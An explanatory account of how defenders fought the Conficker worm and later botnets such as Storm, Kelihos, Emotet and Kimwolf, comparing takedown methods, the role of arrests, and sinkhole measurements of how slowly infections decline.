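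On 28 January 2009 Support Intelligence asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own chronology, describes a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February. The companies that ran the five original endings agreed to block Conficker's names themselves, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees. The Chinese authorities, whose .cn ending was among those version B had added, also agreed quickly. By the time the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's authors.

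Some of the domain names already had owners. One that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have slowed or failed under traffic from millions of them. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes.

Four days after the group's announcement, researchers received a sample of another version, usually called B++. (Microsoft calls it C and shifts its later letters accordingly.) It could accept a signed update sent directly to it from any address on the internet, without looking up a domain name. The authors had altered only three of the 297 routines in version B and added about 39. The Rendon Group treats B++ as a direct challenge to the blocking campaign. But four days is very little time to write and release a new version, so the authors may have been reacting to the registrations in January, or may have planned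 the change anyway.

### Version C: 50,000 names and a second channel

The worm's authors released version C on about 5 March, three weeks after the group's announcement. In *Conficker C Analysis*, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) estimated that it left as little as 15% of version B's code unchanged. Version C could not infect new computers and only upgraded machines that already had Conficker.

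Conficker's authors delivered version C through domain names that the Conficker Working Group had failed to block. The Rendon Group dates these mistakes to 10 and 17 March but elsewhere counts three missed names. The third may explain the first upgrades, which happened on 5 March. Nearly a million machines changed to version C. Porras and colleagues knew of none that had been running version A.

Version C made blocking much harder, as the numbers show.

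| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names generated per day | 250 | 250 | 50,000 |
| Top-level endings (.com, .fr and so on) | 5 | 8 | 110 |
| Names each machine tried | all, every 3 hours | all, every 2 hours | 500, once a day |
| Machines that one name could reach in a day | nearly all online | nearly all online | about 1% |

The defenders had to block every domain name every day, because the worm's authors needed only one free name on a day of their choosing. If the defenders missed one name in a thousand, they would leave one open every two days with the 500 daily names of versions A and B together, and 50 open every day with 50,000 daily names. The authors could compute the lists in advance and check which names were free, so they only had to wait for a mistake.

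The group missed far fewer than one domain name in a thousand. Versions A and B generated about 17,000 names from 12 February to 17 March, so three misses would be fewer than one in 5,000. Even so, the group lost nearly a million machines through the names it missed.

The longer list also made it harder for the worm's authors to reach infected machines. A machine could take over four hours to try 500 names, so trying all 50,000 would have taken more than two weeks. Each machine therefore picked 500 at random, which gave it only a 1% chance of trying any particular name. To reach 63% of the machines in one day, the authors would have had to register about 100 names.

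One domain name could still be enough to spread an update widely, because version C machines could also pass updates to one another. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reconstructed this peer-to-peer channel, which Conficker's authors had disguised more heavily than any other part of the worm. When two infected machines connected, they compared the version numbers of their latest files, and the one with the newer file sent it to the other. Stuxnet's copies did much the same within a local network, but Conficker's did it across the internet. If one per cent of a million machines had received an update from a single domain, those 10,000 machines could each have updated every outdated machine they met.

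Machines infected with version C found each other by trying internet addresses, so there was no central server or membership list for defenders to seize. Files sent this way also needed a valid signature. In September 2009 Porras and colleagues wrote that defenders had no way to hinder this channel comparable to blocking domain names. Some members of the group suspected that the worm's authors had added the 50,000 domain names mainly to waste the group's time.

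Version C also resisted removal. It switched off Windows updates and the safe mode that people use for repairs, and it deleted the saved settings needed to return the computer to an earlier state. Once a second it checked for 23 kinds of security and repair program and closed any it found. It also blocked websites whose names contained strings such as "microsoft", "virus" or "conficker", which made it harder for owners to download a fix.

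Researchers at the Honeynet Project, a volunteer security group, found a way to detect version C over a network, and by 30 March several common scanning tools had added the method. Administrators could then find infected machines without relying on software that the worm had disabled.

ICANN meanwhile had about three weeks to reach the operators of more than 100 national domain endings, which it had never tried to do in an emergency. Some of its contact details were out of date. The great majority of operators agreed to help, but some wanted a court order before they would block anything, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

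### Why 1 April passed quietly

Researchers had found the date 1 April 2009 in version C's code. On that day, machines infected with version C would start looking up domain names, but they would do nothing new unless the worm's authors had put a file at one of those names, which the authors could do just as well on any later day. Newspapers and television speculated about an attack on 1 April, while the group told journalists that it expected no major event.

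Nothing happened. The Rendon Group says the defenders had blocked all the names, but it also says a few national operators thought the blocking would break their countries' rules, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps some names were unblocked and the worm's authors didn't use them. They had little reason to act on a day when security researchers were watching, or to use the names at all when they had the peer-to-peer channel.

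About a week later, on 7 or 8 April, they used that channel to send version C machines a new version, E, which installed two programs from other criminals. Waledac sent spam, and SpyProtect 2009 was a fake antivirus program that frightened people into paying for it. Version E also spread to new machines through the original Windows flaw. On 3 May it removed itself and left version C in place.

The built-in end date suggests that the authors had rented out the botnet for a month. When the Rendon Group completed its study in June 2010, it knew of no new version or instructions since the end date.

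### What the group achieved

Most of the people The Rendon Group interviewed thought their biggest success was denying the worm's authors control of the botnet, and all but one called the effort at least a qualified success in preventing a major attack. Those who regarded cleaning infected machines as a goal used phrases such as "absolute failure" to describe that part of the effort. At least five million computers still had the worm. Piscitello likewise concludes that the campaign disrupted the worm's authors' communications but neither eradicated the worm nor fully dismantled the botnet.

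The working group kept the worm's authors from controlling most machines with versions A and B, which were the larger part of the botnet. It didn't cut them off from version C, since they reached those machines in April through a channel that the group couldn't block. The only large-scale use of the botnet that both The Rendon Group and SRI describe took place after the working group had organised almost all of the world's domain name registries against it.

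Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. In early 2009, Porras and colleagues put active infections at under one million for version A and under three million for version B. The security company F-Secure estimated 15 million at the peak. Each copy of the worm reported how many computers it had infected, but adding up these reports counted some computers more than once, because copies also reinfected computers that already had the worm. When Porras and colleagues added up the reports for just seven countries, they got more than 27 million, which they considered vastly inflated.

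Blocking worked better than cleaning partly because far fewer people had to agree to it. About 110 registries controlled all the names, and ICANN could find out whom to contact. The infected machines belonged to millions of owners, and the group had no authority over any of them. Many didn't know they had the worm, which used little of a computer's capacity. Microsoft had released a cleaning tool on 11 January, but it didn't reach people who never updated Windows. Even careful owners could fail, as when hospitals cleaned computers attached to medical equipment and then reinfected them with USB drives.

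In February, some members had believed they only needed to delay the worm's authors until people patched and cleaned their machines. Version C infections fell from over a million internet addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, but the number with versions A and B hardly changed. The group therefore had to keep blocking names indefinitely, and its members were mostly volunteers with other jobs. Several described exhaustion to The Rendon Group, and one thought that Zeus, a botnet that criminals used for theft, had grown so large because "we were all working on Conficker".

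Piscitello's main criticism is that blocking names "does not scale". Conficker's authors could make the list 200 times longer by changing their program, while the defenders had to recruit 100 more organisations and keep them interested. By the time The Rendon Group finished its study, some national registries had said they would stop blocking version C's names. The original registries were still blocking the names used by versions A and B.

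### Whether the authors lost or gave up

By April 2010 some researchers thought Conficker's authors had given up on it. Vincent Weafer of Symantec told Dark Reading (2010) that the authors had "effectively abandoned" the botnet in May 2009, although 6.5 million machines still had the worm.

The main evidence that the authors gave up comes from version C. In May 2009 they had hundreds of thousands of machines, a channel that nobody could block and the only key that could sign updates. They could have rented out the botnet again, but as far as anyone has shown, they didn't. The working group's blocking can't explain this. The Rendon Group also remarks that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest". Several of its interviewees thought a determined author would have found another unblocked domain name and used it to recover the version A and B machines.

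Defenders may still have influenced the decision. They had made the botnet less valuable by cutting the authors off from most of it. They had also made it famous. There was a reward for the authors' capture, and police in several countries were interested. One member of the group thought they had deterred the author just by making the work harder. That seems plausible if the author wanted easy money, as most of the evidence suggests. Version A tried from the start to download fake security software, and version E sold the same kind of software. Mark Bowden, a journalist who wrote a book about Conficker, also said that its creators apparently wanted to make money (WYSO, 2011).

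Other theories have less support. Some researchers suspected a government because the program was so skilfully written, but The Rendon Group found little public evidence for this. Others suggested that Conficker was a diversion from other malware or a test of the defenders. That would explain why its authors did so little with it, but not why they worked so hard to keep control of it.

Criminals may also have earned more from Conficker than this account suggests. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) says that nobody used the botnet for anything but a low-yield fake-antivirus campaign. But a review of Bowden's book in The American Scholar says 16 hackers were arrested in Ukraine for using Conficker to steal $72 million from bank accounts. Infected machines accepted only files signed by the worm's authors, so if the review is right, the thieves presumably either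 had the authors' help or used an altered copy of the worm.

Bowden told PBS that the creators had still not been publicly identified, though he thought the FBI might know who they were. Without the creators' account, the evidence shows at most that the defenders reduced the creators' potential gain and increased their risk, and that the creators then chose to stop. A more stubborn or better-paid team might have continued.

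### The people behind each version

The daily list of names came from a fixed rule with the date as its input, not from adaptation by the worm, so the defenders could compute the names months ahead. Conficker had no way to change its own method when its names were blocked. Each time, people had to notice the blocking, write a new version and send it out, which took them between two and seven weeks.

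The people behind Conficker followed the defenders' work closely. Version B used MD6, a method for checking files that its inventor, Ronald Rivest of MIT, had published only about two months earlier. Rivest's group then corrected a bug in its own program, and version C contained the identical correction. Porras and colleagues think that a different and less sophisticated programmer wrote the peer-to-peer part, because its style and programming language differ from those of the rest.

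Conficker's authors also made a mistake that the worm could not correct. The mistake confined the random search for victims in versions A and B to a quarter of the internet's addresses. The peer-to-peer part of version C still searched all of them for other infected machines, so the authors may never have noticed the mistake.

Cutting infected machines off from the authors therefore stopped upgrades as well as new orders. The version A machines, which as far as SRI knew never received an upgrade, kept using the same exploit and computing the same kind of list as in November 2008, so defenders did not have to analyze that version again. A worm that could write its own upgrades would not have needed the channel that the group spent more than a year blocking.

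Conficker could still spread without its authors. In May 2009 Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them repeatedly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders took over the worm's domain names.

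## Botnets built to survive takedown, from Storm to Emotet

Nobody outside the group knows why Conficker's authors stopped using their botnet, so the case is a poor test of whether takedowns work. Botnets that defenders cut off on a known date are better tests. Many of their operators expected a takedown and designed their command channels to survive one.

### Four designs and their weak points

The simplest botnet is controlled by one central server. In early botnets this was usually a chat server, where the operator posted commands in a channel that the infected computers, or bots, read. Defenders could run a captured copy of the malware, see which server it contacted, and get that server shut down. This method still works on very large botnets if defenders can reach the servers. Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026) reports that 200 servers in the Netherlands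 managed the botnet until their hosting provider took it offline.

Some operators hide the server with a method called fast flux. The bots look up a domain name, and the operator keeps pointing that name at different infected computers, which pass messages on to the real server. Shutting down one of those computers has almost no effect, but the registry that manages the domain name can still cut off the bots by suspending the name. Conficker avoided this weakness by using a new list of names each day.

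A peer-to-peer botnet can run without a central server or a domain name. Each bot keeps a peer list of some other bots' addresses, and the bots pass orders to one another. Defenders attack the peer lists. As Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2013), bots have to cooperate with machines whose identity they can't check, so a defender's computer can join the network and hand out false addresses.

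The most elaborate botnets combine these methods in layers. Ordinary bots connect only to relays, many of which are also infected machines, and the relays connect to servers further back. If the relays stop responding, the bots switch to a fallback channel, such as a list of generated domain names. Defenders then have to block both channels at once, or the operator will use the remaining one.

### Storm's hidden mailboxes

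Storm, which first appeared at the end of 2006, was the most widespread of the early peer-to-peer botnets. People called it the Storm Worm, but it infected a computer only when somebody opened an email attachment or followed a link. The operators disguised their emails as greeting cards or news, including news of the European windstorm that gave the botnet its name.

Storm's bots found their control servers through Overnet, an existing file-sharing network. Anyone could publish an item there under a key, and anyone who knew the key could look up the item. Each bot computed one of 32 keys from the date and a random number, then searched for it. The operators had already published the location of a control server under that key. The keys worked like Conficker's daily domain names, except that no registry managed them, so defenders had nobody to ask for help.

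In *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) showed that they could learn the keys in advance by running Storm on a computer with its clock set forward. They first tried to surround a key with fake computers that would catch every search for it, but this failed because Overnet spread copies of each item across the whole network. They then flooded a key with so many false entries that a search ended before it reached a real one. The operators' entries almost vanished from the results within minutes, but came back when the researchers stopped.

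Flooding therefore worked only while somebody kept it up, and it had to cover all of the roughly 1,000 keys a day that the different versions of Storm used between them. A more thorough search could still find the real entries, so the operators could have defeated the attack by changing how their program searched.

Nobody fully took down Storm. Starting in October 2007, its operators moved it to a private, encrypted network of the same design, and it faded during 2008. Waledac, another spam botnet, appeared that December.

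### One operator behind three botnets

Waledac had a layer of relays between its ordinary bots and its servers. In February 2010 Microsoft obtained a US court order that cut off 277 of Waledac's domain names, while researchers filled the bots' peer lists with false addresses. Police made no arrests. Kelihos, which Rossow and colleagues describe as Waledac's presumed successor, appeared late that year.

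Defenders sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. A Kelihos bot prioritized the newest addresses it received and allowed another machine to replace its whole peer list at once. Defenders sent the bots lists containing only sinkholes, and the bots passed these on to machines that the defenders couldn't contact directly.

The attack worked both times, but it captured only machines already infected with Kelihos. The operators still had the program, so they altered it and started again on other computers. A second version was circulating about four months after the first takedown, and a third was circulating within days of the second takedown.

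Kelihos ended in April 2017, when Spanish police arrested a Russian, Peter Levashov, in Barcelona and the FBI took over the botnet. Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted running Storm and Waledac as well as Kelihos. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the 2017 operation again worked by manipulating peer lists. A similar method had failed to stop Kelihos in 2011 and 2012, but this time the operator was in custody.

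### Which designs resisted attack

Rossow and colleagues tried their attacks on live botnets in 2012. They first counted infected machines in two ways. A crawler asks each bot for its peer list and contacts the machines on it, while a sensor joins the botnet and waits for bots to contact it. On the larger of the Sality botnet's two networks, the crawler found about 22,000 internet addresses in a day and the sensor about 912,000. Most bots sit behind a firewall or home router, where a crawler can't reach them.

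The researchers also checked whether defenders could send the bots false commands, such as one to remove the malware. That had been possible with Storm and Waledac, which didn't require commands to be digitally signed. All the peer-to-peer botnets still active in 2012 required signed commands.

The main test was sinkholing, in which defenders get their own machines onto the bots' peer lists, remove the real entries, and then make sure the bots don't switch to a fallback channel. Results differed greatly across the four active botnet families.

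| Botnet | Adding a sinkhole | Removing real entries | Fallback channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Easy | Whole list at once | Fast-flux domain name | Easy to take over |
| ZeroAccess | Needs constant repetition | Whole list at once in version 1, 16 entries per message in version 2 | None | Feasible over time |
| Zeus | Easy | Up to ten entries per message | Generated domain names | Only temporary unless defenders also block the names |
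| Sality | Sinkhole must earn a good reputation | Very hard for most bots | None | Highly resistant |

Sality's strength was a reputation score. Each bot raised a neighbour's score when it answered correctly and lowered it otherwise, and could drop only neighbours with low scores from its list. The researchers' sinkholes earned good scores by behaving exactly like bots, but they couldn't displace other machines with good scores. The researchers found one way round this, which worked only on bots they could contact directly.

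A strong design doesn't fully explain why some botnets last. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets in 2012, although the tests showed that defenders could sinkhole it. It may have survived because nobody had yet tried to take it down.

The researchers also tested cutting bots off from one another without redirecting them, but only on one machine at a time. They didn't want to do this to a whole botnet because defenders can't undo it and would lose the record of infected machines that a sinkhole provides.

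### Sality's defences wore out

Sality survived for another 13 years, until CrowdStrike, a security company, sinkholed it on 31 August 2026 in an operation with US and European authorities. A Sality bot checks every 40 minutes whether the machines on its peer list still respond. CrowdStrike used these checks to invalidate the real entries and insert its own.

CrowdStrike argues that the operator could not have repaired Sality's weaknesses. The malware spreads by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have had to compete with old copies for the same files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it. Something like this seems to have happened once, when a version that fixed a serious flaw formed a second, separate network. Defenders could therefore spend years studying a communication method that never changed.

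The botnet had lost most of its machines before the takedown, presumably because people replaced their old computers. Europol says it once gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), but CrowdStrike puts the final number at just over 15,000.

CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main payload of the past eight years, which redirected cryptocurrency payments, stole at least $150,000. That is little for a botnet of this age, but Sality spread by itself and took hardly any effort to run. The authorities announced no arrest, and it's too early to tell whether the operator will try again.

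### GameOver Zeus and TrickBot

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus in the 2012 tests, stole bank logins. Some infected computers relayed the stolen data, and the operators changed these relays often. A bot that had gone seven days without an update tried a set of fixed addresses. If these failed, it tried a list of 1,000 domain names that changed every week. Rossow and colleagues concluded that a lasting takedown would require attacking the peer lists and getting several domain registries to cooperate.

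The FBI and its partners did both in an operation they announced on 2 June 2014. They replaced the entries in the peer lists and used court orders to stop the bots from reaching the operators through the generated names. US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but nobody has caught him. A new version appeared less than six weeks after the announcement. It dropped the peer-to-peer network, relied on generated domain names, and never came close to the size of the original.

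TrickBot appeared in 2016 and also started by stealing from bank accounts. It later became mainly a loader, malware that installs other malware, often for paying customers. Its bots received commands from many servers, some reached through hacked routers, and it had a fallback domain name outside the normal registries.

In September 2020 somebody, reportedly US Cyber Command, sent TrickBot's bots a false configuration that listed each bot's own address as that of its control server. In October Microsoft obtained a court order against the real servers. Microsoft said that by 18 October it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including 58 of the 59 that TrickBot's operators had added during the takedown.

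TrickBot was active again within weeks. In 2021, police arrested two people who had worked on its code, but not its leaders. By early 2022 the operators had newer tools, and they shut TrickBot down themselves.

### Emotet: seizure, removal and return

Emotet began in 2014 as another program for stealing from bank accounts and became one of the most important loaders. Its operators hired it out to other criminals, who used it to install their own malware. Sophos lists TrickBot and the ransomware Ryuk among the programs that Emotet's victims routinely ended up with. Emotet spread through emails, many with infected Word documents attached. The US Justice Department said that it infected over 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

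Emotet's bots contacted a layer of relays, often hacked web servers, which passed messages to the operators' own servers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced on 27 January 2021 that authorities from eight countries had taken control of this infrastructure. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that they seized several hundred servers. Ukrainian police identified two people they accused of keeping the servers running, but Emotet's leaders remained free.

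The police could now send the bots anything the operators could have sent. Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021) describes the plan to push an update through the seized servers to every infected computer that still contacted them. The German federal police prepared the update, which first made the bots report only to police-controlled servers and then, on 25 April, removed Emotet from the computers. The three-month delay gave administrators time to find infected machines and check them for other malware.

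The Emotet takedown came much closer to eradication than the campaigns against Conficker or Kelihos. Conficker accepted only signed updates, so defenders could not send a removal program through it. Rossow and colleagues suggested in 2013 that police might get around this problem by seizing the equipment from which an operator sent commands. They also discussed removing malware by exploiting flaws in the bots, but warned that this could damage the infected computers. Police could deliver the Emotet file without exploiting a flaw, because the bots already accepted updates from the seized servers.

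The uninstaller still changed computers whose owners hadn't asked for it. It couldn't reach computers that were switched off or had lost contact with the servers, and it didn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed, including TrickBot.

On 14 November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet. Previously, Emotet had installed TrickBot. Emotet's operators, or whoever now had the code, could start with computers TrickBot had already infected instead of building a botnet from nothing.

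Rossow and colleagues had warned that a loader could recover from a sinkhole in a similar way, through the malware it had already installed, so they advised defenders to check those programs first. By then TrickBot had also spread by other means, so the computers that received the new Emotet hadn't necessarily carried the old version.

Emotet recovered only part of its former size. In March 2022 the network company Lumen reported about 130,000 bots, far fewer than the earlier 1.6 million, although that total covers more than nine months and so isn't directly comparable. The operators stopped sending emails in July 2022, started again in November, and ran another campaign in March 2023. There has been little Emotet activity since.

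The takedown is probably not the only reason for this decline. Emotet had relied heavily on macros, small programs inside documents, and in 2022 Microsoft began blocking them in Office files from the internet. Emotet's operators tried other file types, apparently with less success. In 2024 police were still asking the public for information about a suspected leader known as "Odd".

### Operation Endgame

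Since May 2024, European and North American police have jointly attacked loaders and related malware in a campaign called Operation Endgame. Ransomware gangs often buy access to company networks from the people who run these programs, so one takedown can affect many gangs. In the first round, police disrupted over 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domain names, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. They later went after the botnets' customers as well.

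The second round of Operation Endgame, in May 2025, took down about 300 servers and produced 20 international arrest warrants. In June 2026 the police and their partners acted against 326 servers used by two loaders, SocGholish and Amadey, and by StealC, which steals passwords. SocGholish tricked visitors to hacked websites into installing malware. Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* (2026) compares these rounds and notes that the authorities announced no arrests in June.

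Microsoft had linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May 2026. It cut the operators off from over 18,000 computers, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). Even if all of these were among the 140,000, they would make up only about an eighth of that total.

Police took down another 102 StealC servers in November, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). The June operation had not eliminated StealC. The operators may have rebuilt in the five months between, or the police may have missed some servers the first time.

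Europol links SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian group it also holds responsible for the earlier Zeus and Dridex malware, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026). If that is right, the group kept operating after the disruption of several of its products.

### Kimwolf and the address book nobody can seize

Kimwolf, an Android version of the older botnet Aisuru, has been active since at least August 2025. Its operators sold attacks that flood websites with traffic, as well as access to the internet connections of infected devices' owners. The security company Synthient found over two million infected devices, mostly cheap, unofficial Android TV boxes, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026). Synthient saw about 12 million internet addresses a week,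 roughly six per device, so counting addresses would have greatly exaggerated the botnet's size. US prosecutors say only that Kimwolf infected over a million devices.

A home router normally blocks outside connections to a TV box. But many of these boxes seem to have come with software that rents out the owner's internet connection, and Kimwolf's operators used the rental services to reach devices inside the home. IPIDEA, a large rental service, closed this route on 27 December 2025.

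Defenders had already taken down Kimwolf's servers several times. On 12 December, according to Clubic's *Kimwolf, le botnet qui cible votre TV, mais aussi votre box internet*, the operators began storing the servers' addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of computers. No registry can delete an entry from it. Defenders can read an address and try to shut down the server, but the operators can then publish a new address. Kimwolf's commands also carry digital signatures, so reading the addresses doesn't let defenders control the bots.

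On 19 March 2026, police seized the infrastructure of Kimwolf and three rival botnets and searched a suspect's home in Ottawa. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested the suspect on 20 May. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. According to CyberMaterial, court records indicate that Kimwolf was operating again after the seizure. In August, *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) described a seventh version that had been running since February, before the seizure.

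The suspect has not been convicted, and nobody has shown publicly who runs the newer version. If he did operate Kimwolf, somebody else may have had the code, or he may have been one of several operators. Removing a botnet without fixing the infected devices can also leave more of them for its rivals. The four botnets that police disrupted in March had been competing for the same vulnerable machines.

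### Do takedowns last only when the police catch the operators?

| Botnet | Design | Takedown | Operators | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Peer-to-peer | None; faded in 2008 | Levashov free until 2017 | Waledac, December 2008 |
| Waledac | Peer-to-peer with relays | February 2010: domains cut off, false peer lists | Levashov still free | Kelihos, late 2010 |
| Kelihos, first two versions | Peer-to-peer, fast-flux fallback | September 2011 and March 2012: false peer lists | Levashov still free | New versions after about four months, then within days |
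| Kelihos, final version | Peer-to-peer | April 2017: false peer lists | Levashov arrested | No known return |
| GameOver Zeus | Peer-to-peer, relays, generated domains | June 2014: false peer lists, domains blocked | Bogachev charged, never caught | Much smaller version in under six weeks |
| TrickBot | Many servers, relays, fallback domain | September–October 2020: false configuration, servers disabled | Two arrests in 2021, leaders free | Active again within weeks |
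| Emotet | Layers of servers and relays | January 2021: servers seized; uninstaller in April | Two suspects identified, leaders free | Back in under ten months |

Four botnets in the table fit the idea that a takedown lasts only if the police catch the operators, though they don't prove it. Kelihos is the best evidence, because defenders used much the same technique each time and the botnet stayed down only after Levashov's arrest. With Waledac, TrickBot and Emotet, operators or leaders stayed free and the botnet or a successor returned.

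GameOver Zeus fits less well. Bogachev was still free and somebody quickly released a new version, but the original botnet never recovered. The charges may have discouraged him, or losing its main and fallback channels at once may have damaged the botnet too badly. Conficker is a clearer exception, because its creators apparently never used the botnet again even though nobody had publicly identified them. The Kimwolf case suggests that arresting a suspect may not be enough to stop a botnet.

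The cases in the table are also not all independent. One man ran Storm, Waledac and Kelihos, and Emotet came back with TrickBot's help. That leaves perhaps three independent groups of operators, and only one arrest of a leader. That arrest coincided with a takedown, so nobody can separate their effects.

Police don't arrest operators at random. Levashov travelled to Spain, while Bogachev is thought to have stayed in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens. Operators who risk travelling abroad may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as whether they have partners who could run the botnet without them.

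Whether a botnet has returned is also partly a matter of judgement. Waledac looks like Storm's successor mainly because the same man ran both. When Emotet disappeared in 2021, its customers could hire other loaders, so victims may have gained less than the fall in Emotet infections suggests. Some operators gave up or moved on for their own reasons, as TrickBot's did in 2022, so a long period of inactivity after a takedown isn't always due to the takedown.

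The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a takedown by itself usually only delays a botnet, by a few days to about ten months in these cases. Each time a botnet returned, people had kept the old code or written new code, and had found new servers or infected machines. They didn't always fix the weakness that defenders had exploited. Rossow and colleagues judged the third version of Kelihos open to the same attack as the first two. Arrests can prevent a return only because these botnets depended on people to rebuild them. If software could rebuild itself, catching its author would no longer stop it from coming back.

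## Measurements of how long infections last after a worm is stopped

After a takedown or an arrest, infected computers keep trying to reach the operator until someone removes the malware or discards the machine. Sinkhole logs of these attempts are the best record of how long infections last.

### Counting computers by their addresses

A sinkhole usually records the time and internet address of each contact, but nothing that identifies the computer. Many home internet providers regularly change their customers' addresses, so one computer can appear in the logs as several. Offices, and sometimes whole providers, put many computers behind one address, which can make a group of infected computers look like a single one.

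Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied Conficker's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The logs for 2009 alone contain 223 million IP addresses, many times more than any serious estimate of the number of infected computers. The overcount also varies by country. German customers typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months, so a weekly count of addresses would make Germany look far worse than the Netherlands even if both had equally many infections.

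The researchers therefore used the average number of addresses seen per hour. Few addresses change within an hour, so this avoids most double counting. It misses infected computers that are switched off or don't call in during that hour, so it can't be used as a total. But if it always includes about the same fraction of infected computers, it still gives the right rate of decline.

Shared addresses were harder to correct for. The researchers left out India, where providers often put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where swings lasting several months suggested nationwide traffic filtering. China's count dropped sharply in late 2010, possibly because computers there had moved to a newer kind of address that the sinkholes couldn't record. The sinkholes also failed at times, once for several weeks, and each failure looked like a sudden fall in infections.

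### Conficker's half-life

Conficker infections kept rising long after defenders had cut most of the botnet off from its creators. In the 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues compared, infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the Conficker Working Group started blocking domain names. No outside event explains why they then began to fall. Microsoft had released the patch in 2008, and infections were already falling when police arrested people linked to the botnet in mid-2011. The researchers think the worm had run out of vulnerable computers.

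They fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth in each country and a steady percentage decline to what followed. If H is the number of infected machines at the peak, the number t weeks later is

He^(−γt)

Here γ is the rate of removal minus the rate of new infection. Because the worm was still infecting machines, owners were cleaning or discarding them at a higher rate than γ. The researchers also tried standard epidemic models, which separate the two rates, but for some countries very different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well.

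The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 per week, a decline of 37% a year. The half-life is 0.693/γ, or 77 weeks, which is about a year and a half.

| Countries | Decline per year | Half-life | Time to fall from 1,000,000 machines to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest (γ about 0.005) | 23% | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Median (γ = 0.009) | 37% | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| Fastest (γ above 0.013) | over 50% | under 1 year | under 10 years |

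The last column assumes that the decline continues at the same rate, which nobody can confirm from less than four years of decline. The worldwide decline should also slow over time, because the countries that clean up slowly make up a growing share of the remaining infections. If two countries start with equal numbers of infections and half-lives of 1 and 2.7 years, the slower one has almost 99% of the remaining infections after ten years.

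DomainTools, a company that sells data about internet domains, later reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared, in about 2015. Projecting from that count, a half-life of 77 weeks would leave about 4,000 in October 2026, and the rate in the countries where infections declined most slowly would leave about 40,000.

Monitoring also tends to lapse as infections become rare. Jisc, which runs Britain's academic network, switched off its own Conficker detection because a handful of alerts a day no longer justified the work (Jisc, 2014). It continued to pass on reports from others, such as the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects sinkhole data and sends it to network owners.

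WannaCry also lasted well beyond 2017, though its numbers are harder to interpret. In December 2018, Kryptos Logic reported that about 630,000 addresses had contacted the kill-switch domain in one week. That count includes many computers more than once and leaves out those infected with versions that don't check the domain. Sophos found in 2019 that such versions were still spreading widely. They could no longer encrypt files, so owners had little reason to look for them.

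### Did national clean-up programmes help?

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes to help people clean infected computers. The programmes typically collected data from sinkholes and other sources, told internet providers which customers had infections, and offered those customers help. Germany's programme, for example, had a call centre and a website with free removal tools.

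Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than elsewhere. Their test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. This is evidence against a large effect, but the test compared a handful of countries with more than 50 others, so it could easily have missed a small or moderate one. The German centre also opened only in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier.

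Most infections in these countries were at the consumer internet providers that the programmes worked with, so the programmes had targeted the right networks. But the providers may have ignored the notices, because defenders had already neutralised the botnet and helping customers costs money. The Netherlands is a partial exception. Between 2010 and 2013, the consumer providers' share of Dutch infections fell from 72% to 37%, so their customers' machines must have been cleaned much faster than those on other networks. The two largest Dutch providers had been running their own clean-up programmes.

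Differences between countries in the peak number of infections are easier to explain. At the peak, infections ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, two measures accounted for 78% of the variation. One was software piracy, and the other was an index of a country's access to computers and networks and its skill in using them. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy, other things being equal. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy.

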